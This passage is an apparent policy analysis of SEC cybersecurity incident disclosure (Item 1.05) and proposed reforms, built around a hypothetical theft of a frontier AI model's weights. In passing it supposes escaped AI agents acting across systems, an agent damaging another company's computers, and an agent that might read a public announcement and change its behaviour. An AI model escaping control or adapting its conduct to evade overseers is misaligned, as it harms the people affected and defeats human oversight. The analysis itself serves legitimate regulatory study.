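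The rule creates an opportunity for extortion, but this does not clearly discourage private warnings. A gang can threaten to report a company only if the company has kept quiet. The threat also makes exposure more likely, which moves the company toward the second row of the table, where calling the FBI is the less damaging choice. The same would apply if a thief stole a model's weights and threatened to tell the SEC.

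### Do companies hide the worst attacks?

The 0.72% and 3.56% in the worked example come from research by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarized in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They studied attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, separating those the company disclosed from those it withheld and outsiders later discovered. Shares fell by 0.3% in the three days after a company's own disclosure and by 0.72% in a month. After outsiders exposed an attack, shares fell by 1.5% in three days and 3.56% in a month.

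The researchers concluded that companies hide their more serious attacks. Investors punishing the concealment could instead explain part of the larger fall, but the companies' damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records also indicated that the hidden attacks were more severe. The researchers also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that it has happened.

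Amir, Levi and Livne found that companies in high-tech industries, which they used as a stand-in for a high risk of lawsuits, were more likely to disclose attacks. This fits poorly with their suspicion that fear of lawsuits was the real reason companies stayed silent. Their explanation is that a lawsuit over concealing an attack is worse than one over the attack itself. Companies followed by more analysts also disclosed more. Leading AI developers are high-tech companies followed by many analysts, so on this evidence they should be among the more candid.

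All the attacks predate Item 1.05. Bell's doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), found that companies have disclosed breaches far more quickly since the rule, though their first reports are shorter and less specific. The faster disclosure suggests that lawyers did not mostly respond to the rule by dragging out investigations. Bell also found that the market reacts more strongly to a Form 8-K than to other breach announcements, even after adjusting for severity, so the rule may have made each disclosure more damaging to the company.

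State laws that require companies to notify people whose data they have lost provide some evidence for the critics. Ostertág and Stanek cite a study of 3,615 US companies from 1997 to 2019, which found that shares were more likely to crash after a state adopted such a law. Another paper they cite attributes the higher risk to managers withholding bad news, though a crash is only indirect evidence of what managers hid.

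Investors lose money when companies withhold cyberattacks from them. In a later paper, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks were exposed. Managers were more likely to trade on an attack when disclosure depended on their own judgment than when state law clearly required them to report it.

### When candor pays

The security company FireEye announced on December 8, 2020, that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defenses. It was already working with the FBI, and it published ways to detect the stolen tools. Its shares fell about 13% the next day. FireEye kept investigating and traced the intrusion to SolarWinds' software, which neither SolarWinds nor the US government had known was compromised. It published that finding on December 13, and that night CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the software. By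 the end of the month, FireEye's shares were well above their price before the December 8 announcement.

FireEye sells the skill it was displaying, so few companies could expect the same reward. But many choose publicity when they could avoid it. According to American Banker, Debevoise counted 29 companies that reported material incidents under Item 1.05 and 50 that used the voluntary route in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in May 2024. Some of the 50 probably expected the news to leak.

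### Has the rule reduced calls to the FBI or CISA?

There appears to be no public evidence either way. Amir and his colleagues, Bell, and the share-price studies all measured what companies told investors, and a company that hid an attack from its shareholders may still have promptly told the FBI.

A good test would compare how often listed and private companies reported similar attacks to the government before and after December 2023. If the critics are right, reports from listed companies should have fallen relative to those from private companies. The FBI and CISA could make this comparison with their own records, but outsiders cannot, because companies make these reports in confidence. The total number of reports would not be enough to answer the question, since it also depends on the number of attacks.

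### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares anything. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The program has received more than two million reports.

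In 2001, Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety problems, but made the reports confidential and exempted the controllers from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it. Because reporting became compulsory at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone.

The comparison with aviation holds best for near misses, such as an agent that reaches a hospital's computers but stops before disabling them. Investors may never hear of such an event, and an engineer who noticed it is in much the same position as a pilot who nearly hit a ridge.

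Aviation's model of confidential reporting is weaker for companies. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but no agency can promise a listed developer that its shareholders won't sue. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it would hide little about a handful of frontier developers. Confidential reporting also suits lessons that take months to learn better than a danger that officials must deal with immediately. NASA's program excludes accidents, which government investigators examine and report on in public, and an AI emergency would resemble an accident more than a near miss.

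### Secret loans from central banks

Banks that need emergency loans also fear publicity, because it can start a run. In September 2007 the Bank of England agreed to support Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The BBC reported the news on September 13, before the official announcement, and depositors queued outside branches until the government guaranteed their savings four days later. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, told Parliament that he would have preferred to lend in secret but that European market abuse rules had prevented it. The EU's special disclosure delay for banks now addresses that problem.

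A year later the Bank of England did lend in secret, to RBS and HBOS. The loans peaked at about £62 billion in October 2008, and the public did not learn of them until November 2009. In the meantime, Lloyds' shareholders voted to buy HBOS without knowing that it depended on emergency loans. A judge ruled in 2019 that Lloyds' directors should have told them, though the shareholders lost their case on other grounds.

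American banking offers better evidence of deterrence than the cyber debate does, because economists have measured the effect in interest rates. During the 2007–2008 crisis, banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing source of emergency loans. After Lehman Brothers failed, they paid 1.26 points more. The Federal Reserve did not publish borrowers' names at the time, but banks feared that the market would guess who had borrowed. A promise of confidentiality may therefore not be enough for AI developers either, since there are so few of them that outsiders could often work out which one was in trouble.

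A developer differs from a bank in other respects. Only the central bank can supply the cash that a failing bank needs, so the bank eventually has to ask for it. A developer may know more about its own model than any official does and expect little useful help. Publicity can also cause a sound bank to fail, whereas keeping the theft of a model secret does not reverse it. A developer's case for secrecy is most like a bank's when the announcement itself would cause the damage, for example by pointing attackers to an unfixed flaw.

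A central bank that agrees to keep a loan confidential has usually supervised the borrower or can inspect its books. Officials who received a private warning from an AI developer would have to rely much more on the developer's own account of what its model had done.

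## Which changes to the rules have been proposed, and what would each do?

Financial trade groups want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, while a group of researchers wants it to add a similar item for AI. Other options would keep the rule but give a company more time to disclose, or more legal protection, if it warned a government first.

The stolen-model example helps compare the proposed changes. The imaginary developer, listed only on Nasdaq, discovers the theft on August 3, 2027. Under the current rule, it must file by August 9 if its executives judge the theft material on the day of discovery, or by August 20 if they take two weeks to decide.

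### Repealing Item 1.05

The five trade groups that petitioned for the repeal of Item 1.05 in May 2025 asked again in April 2026, when the SEC was collecting comments on its disclosure rules. SIFMA and the other groups argue that cybersecurity is one risk among many and that older rules already cover it. If Item 1.05 were repealed, companies could still report incidents under Item 8.01. They would still have to discuss material risks in their scheduled reports and avoid half-truths.

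The groups also count Regulation FD among the remaining safeguards, which overstates the protection it gives. It stops a company from telling favored investors first, but doesn't require the company to disclose an incident it has told no investors about. The groups also list the SEC's 2011 and 2018 guidance, which the agency had already found inadequate when it adopted the rule.

If the SEC had repealed Item 1.05 before the theft, no SEC form would set a date for announcing it. Nasdaq would still require prompt disclosure, with an allowance for confidential matters. The next firm deadline would be for the developer's next scheduled report. Its second-quarter 10-Q would be due on August 9, but large companies often file early. If the developer had filed in late July, its next report would be due on November 9, day 99. The developer would probably have to mention the theft in that report, because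 a warning that someone *might* steal a model would by then be a half-truth.

Repeal would give governments three months to confer, but only if they knew about the theft. At present, if the company tells no officials, they can still learn of the theft from its Form 8-K when investors do. Repeal would remove that backstop while CISA's reporting rule is still pending, so a developer could lawfully keep a clearly material theft from both investors and the federal government for months. The risk would be smaller if CISA's rule came first and covered AI developers.

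Repeal would have mixed effects on early warnings. In the earlier worked example, a company hesitated to call the FBI because a call made a public filing more likely, and repeal would remove most of that fear. But a company that wants a national-security delay currently has to talk to the FBI, and it would lose that reason to call if there were no filing to delay.

The trade groups point out that Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025 as companies turned to voluntary reports, and they conclude that companies can manage without Item 1.05. But the SEC's staff had asked companies to use voluntary reports for minor incidents, so the shift may only reflect companies following that request. Some companies may also file voluntarily because they expect to have to file under Item 1.05 later, and repeal would remove that pressure.

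### Narrowing it instead

If the SEC keeps its cyber rules, the groups want it to define a cybersecurity incident more narrowly. They suggest adapting a test that banking regulators use for confidential reports. An event would count only if it actually harmed a system or its information. It would also have to materially disrupt or degrade the company's operations or an important business line, or be reasonably likely to do so.

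This suits a bank whose customers cannot access their money, but fits model theft poorly. Copying the weights harms their confidentiality, yet the model keeps running and customers notice nothing. The developer might not have to file unless lawyers could argue that losing exclusive control of a model "degrades" the business. In the slower version of the example, where the logs don't show whether the intruder copied anything, the company might not even be able to establish actual harm.

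The groups also propose two smaller edits that would matter for AI. One would limit the definition to systems within the company's control, which could lead to disputes over whether it covers model weights on rented cloud servers. The other would delete the phrase about a "series of related" occurrences, because the phrase does not specify how similar or how close together the occurrences must be. That complaint is reasonable, but the phrase is also the best basis for treating the scattered actions of escaped agents as one incident.

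The groups also want the SEC to confirm that a legal safe harbor for forward-looking statements covers cyber filings. This could protect an honest forecast of lost sales that turned out wrong. It would not protect a false statement about whether the intruder had taken the weights, since that is an existing fact. The August deadlines would stay the same, though lawyers might worry slightly less about meeting them.

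### Where the SEC's review stands

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in April 2025, wants to cut disclosure that he considers immaterial. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked for comments by April 13 on Regulation S-K, which sets out most of what companies must put in their scheduled reports. By July the SEC had received more than 100 letters.

Several law firms proposed a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit immaterial information that the regulation otherwise requires. Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that this might help. The overlay would hardly affect Item 1.05, which is in Form 8-K and already covers only material incidents. His view of materiality could have a larger effect. He argued that, to be material, information must at least help investors evaluate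 their financial returns, and few AI near misses that cost the company nothing would meet that test.

The SEC aimed to publish a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" in October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). But in early September, Ho's *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures* (2026) reported that the White House had not yet received a draft of this wider proposal for review. On November 13 the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the rules on executive pay, which would usually reduce the number of executives covered from five or more to two. The SEC does not appear to have issued the wider proposal by early December, and Item 1.05 remains in force.

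To repeal Item 1.05, the SEC would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and vote. The commissioners have shown they are willing to remove a rule on a single topic. In May they proposed to rescind the 2024 climate disclosure rules, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). But those rules had never taken effect, and companies have followed Item 1.05 for almost three years. All three commissioners who voted for Item 1.05 have since left the SEC.

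**Semiannual reporting.** On May 5 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-year report, Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), Atkins presented this as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public. The SEC estimated that about 1,195 companies, a fifth of those eligible, would choose it, according to *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), a memo by the law firm Cahill.

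An accounting professor's tracker showed that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Cahill gave a lower total of over 80,000 comments and also described most as hostile, but the firm expected the SEC to adopt the change anyway. It was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

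Semiannual reporting would not change the Form 8-K deadlines, so by itself it would not delay news of the theft. If Item 1.05 were also repealed, the news could come much later. A developer that had filed its half-year report in late July would not have another scheduled report due until February 29, 2028, day 211.

**Lighter rules for new companies.** On May 19, the SEC proposed requiring 60 months of public reporting, up from 12, before a company can be treated as a "large accelerated filer", the category with the strictest reporting requirements. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the change could keep it out of that category until at least late 2031, whatever its size.

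According to Cahill, companies in that category could leave risk factors out of their reports. If Anthropic did so, investors would lose its regular warnings about what its models might do, as well as the statements most likely to become half-truths after an incident. Anthropic might keep the warnings anyway, since they help protect it from lawsuits.

### Adding an AI incident item

Strauss and colleagues proposed a new Form 8-K item for AI in October 2025, modeled on Item 1.05. They define an AI incident as any event that results from using AI and significantly affects the company's business. Their examples are a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A new model or a change to an old one would not by itself count as an incident.

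The researchers argue that investors hear too little about what goes wrong. They used an AI model to classify the AI-related Forms 8-K they had collected, and it rated 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. A dedicated item would give companies an obvious place to report bad news. The researchers also think the cyber rule has worked, because companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable form. The trade groups think the same rule has caused confusion. The early filings partly support both views, since they were quicker but often unclear about whether the incident was material.

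An AI item would close a gap left by Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents. If an agent used an internet connection carelessly left open to damage another company's computers, its developer might have no cybersecurity incident to report, but it could have an AI incident if customers left or regulators stepped in. A decision to shelve an important model after it failed safety tests might also qualify. A worrying test result with no effect on the business would not, because the researchers chose business impact over "abstract AI capability" as the trigger. Large companies could still absorb serious accidents without finding them material.

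In the stolen-model example, the new item would change almost nothing, because Item 1.05 already covers the theft. It would matter more in an emergency that started without a break-in, where it could require the company to disclose the incident within days of determining that it was material. The SEC would then have to decide whether the Attorney General could delay these filings too, since the present exception covers only Item 1.05. Without a new exception, the government could delay disclosure of a stolen model but not of an escaped agent.

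The item could also make some companies more reluctant to warn officials. The proposed trigger includes effects on compliance, so a lawyer might worry that a confidential report to New York or California would be evidence of such an effect. The SEC could avoid this by stating that a report to a government does not count toward the trigger.

The SEC is unlikely to adopt the item while Atkins is chair. In December 2025 he declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks. SIFMA and the other trade groups say he believes the SEC should not write rules for particular topics when its general rules already cover material information. They want him to apply the same reasoning to cybersecurity.

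A more modest part of the researchers' plan, which fits his position better, is for the SEC's staff to publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, as they did for cybersecurity in 2011. Companies would watch for warning signs, such as a jump in harmful outputs or successful attempts to bypass safeguards, and report them to the people who decide on disclosure. That could have helped in cases like OpenAI's, where employees noticed strange behavior weeks before decision-makers understood it. The guidance would create no new deadline, but a developer that recognized an emergency sooner could call the government sooner.

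Strauss and colleagues also want to make it harder for large companies to stay private. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the number of shareholders that triggers public reporting from 500 to 2,000, with a separate limit of 500 for shareholders who do not meet tests of wealth or income. They would count each investor in a pooled investment fund separately, and would require companies to start reporting once they had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. This would subject OpenAI to Form 8-K requirements even if it did not list its shares. Part of the change would need an act of Congress.

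### Extra time in return for a warning

A more direct way to encourage early warnings would be to give companies more time to file in return. Under one possible design, a company that told the FBI or CISA about an incident within two days of discovering it would automatically get ten more business days to file, without needing a finding from the Attorney General. Telecommunications carriers already have a limited version of this for certain breaches.

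The imaginary developer would call by August 5. Its filing deadline would be August 23 instead of August 9, or September 3 if its executives took two weeks to judge the theft material. With the August 23 deadline, officials would have almost three weeks, even if the Justice Department did not answer in time. Without the two-day condition, a company could keep the theft to itself for two weeks, call on the day it judged the theft material, and still get the extra time.

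The main drawback is that investors would buy shares for two more weeks at a price that did not reflect the theft, even though no official had judged that secrecy was useful. Companies with ordinary breaches would also learn to call the FBI just to get the delay. The FBI might then receive hundreds of notices it did not need and have to find the one about a dangerous model among them. The SEC could limit the automatic delay to certain incidents, but companies would then have to work out within two days whether theirs qualified.

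### A delay category for AI

The Justice Department could make delays in disclosing AI incidents more predictable by expanding its guidelines, without any change to the SEC's rule. It could add a category for cases where a model with dangerous capabilities has been stolen and officials are trying to recover it, and another for cases where an AI agent might read the announcement and change its behavior. It could also recognize that governments sometimes need time to work together to protect critical systems.

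With such a category, the developer's request would have a better chance of approval by August 9, and a first delay would last until September 8. Knowing this in advance should make the company more willing to call. But it would still have to file on August 9 if the Justice Department didn't respond, for example during a government shutdown. The SEC could address this by treating silence as permission for a delay of about a week, but this would require changing Item 1.05.

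A category of delay for coordination between governments could be misused, because officials can nearly always use more time. An administration might grant a delay to spare a favored company or itself embarrassment. The department could require officials to name a specific step they expected to finish during the delay, such as seizing a server or fixing a flaw in hospital software. It could also publish a yearly count of the delays it granted and refused.

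### Keeping a warning out of court

Lawmakers could instead bar the use of confidential reports as evidence that an incident was material or that executives knew it was. CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, gives this protection to the reports companies must send to CISA once the agency's rule is final. A broader version would protect reports to state offices, the FBI and the agencies that test AI models. The SEC could promise not to use such reports in its own cases, but only Congress could stop investors from using them in federal lawsuits.

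The developer could then call the FBI on August 3 without worrying that a lawyer would later quote its report to argue that two weeks was too long to decide. Its filing would still be due on August 9 or August 20. This protection addresses the fear of a written record more directly than extra time does, and it does not extend the period in which investors trade without knowing about the incident. It would have to leave the company's logs and emails available to investors. Otherwise, an executive could shield damaging facts by copying them into a report.

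Even so, investors whom a company had deceived would lose useful evidence. A company that no longer feared the record might also take longer to decide that an incident was material. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by protecting only reports made in the first few days, before a company could be expected to know much.

### A sealed filing with the SEC

The rules could require a company that is allowed to delay disclosure to write its Form 8-K on time and file it privately with the SEC. The SEC would publish it on a fixed date, or earlier if the news leaked. Companies already submit draft registration statements to the SEC confidentially, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

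The developer would file under seal on August 9. The SEC would publish the form when the delay ended on September 8, or within hours if the thief posted the model online. The company could not rewrite its first account, so it would be harder to use the delay to prepare a more flattering one. Governments would also have an agreed text ready if news of the theft leaked.

However, the sealed filings would be extremely valuable to thieves. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A description of a stolen frontier model would be worth far more. Companies might also dislike giving an early account to the agency that could later sue them, so requiring a sealed filing from any company that calls the FBI would discourage warnings. Requiring one only from companies that receive a long delay would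 work better.

### Limits on trading

The law already bars insiders from trading on material nonpublic news, but the SEC has to prove what each person knew. A simpler rule would ban directors and executives from trading the company's shares, and the company from buying them back, from the discovery of a serious incident until the company announces it. The House of Representatives passed a related bill, the 8-K Trading Gap Act, in January 2020, but it did not become law. It would have required the SEC to make companies restrict trading by directors and executives between a significant event and the Form 8-K that reported it.

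In the stolen-model example, the ban would run from August 3 to August 9, or to September 8 with a delay. It would make a delay fairer to investors, with little downside beyond some inconvenience for executives who needed to sell. It would not change the filing date or the company's reasons for calling the FBI, and it would not stop the thief or an official who talked. Traders might also notice if several executives abruptly canceled planned sales.

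A trading halt would prevent anyone from buying the developer's shares without knowing about the theft. The SEC can already suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. But if it halted trading in one of the most valuable companies in the world on August 3, investors, journalists and thieves would infer that something was badly wrong. Shareholders could not sell, and traders would bet against the developer's cloud providers and customers instead. A halt makes more sense in the last hour before an announcement, or after a leak, than as a way to keep the theft secret.

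### Requests from allied governments

The United States could also let certain allied governments ask for a delay directly. ESMA's proposal for European markets allows orders from authorities outside the EU. In an American version, the Attorney General might agree in advance to treat a written request from an ally such as Britain or Japan as grounds for a short delay, unless US officials objected.

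Suppose British police trace the stolen model to a server near London and plan to seize it on August 18. Under the current rules, they would have to persuade a US agency to take up their case before August 9. With direct recognition, they could ask for nine more days themselves. The developer would then have a good reason to call them early and to call more than one government, which matters when the stolen model could be used anywhere.

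An allied government might ask for silence to protect one of its own companies or to hide its own part in a failure, and American investors would bear the loss. Each additional government involved also means more people who might leak the news or trade on it. A short time limit and a requirement to give reasons would help reduce these risks. If the developer were also listed in Amsterdam, the arrangement would work only if the Dutch regulator accepted the same request, because news announced there would reach New York at once.
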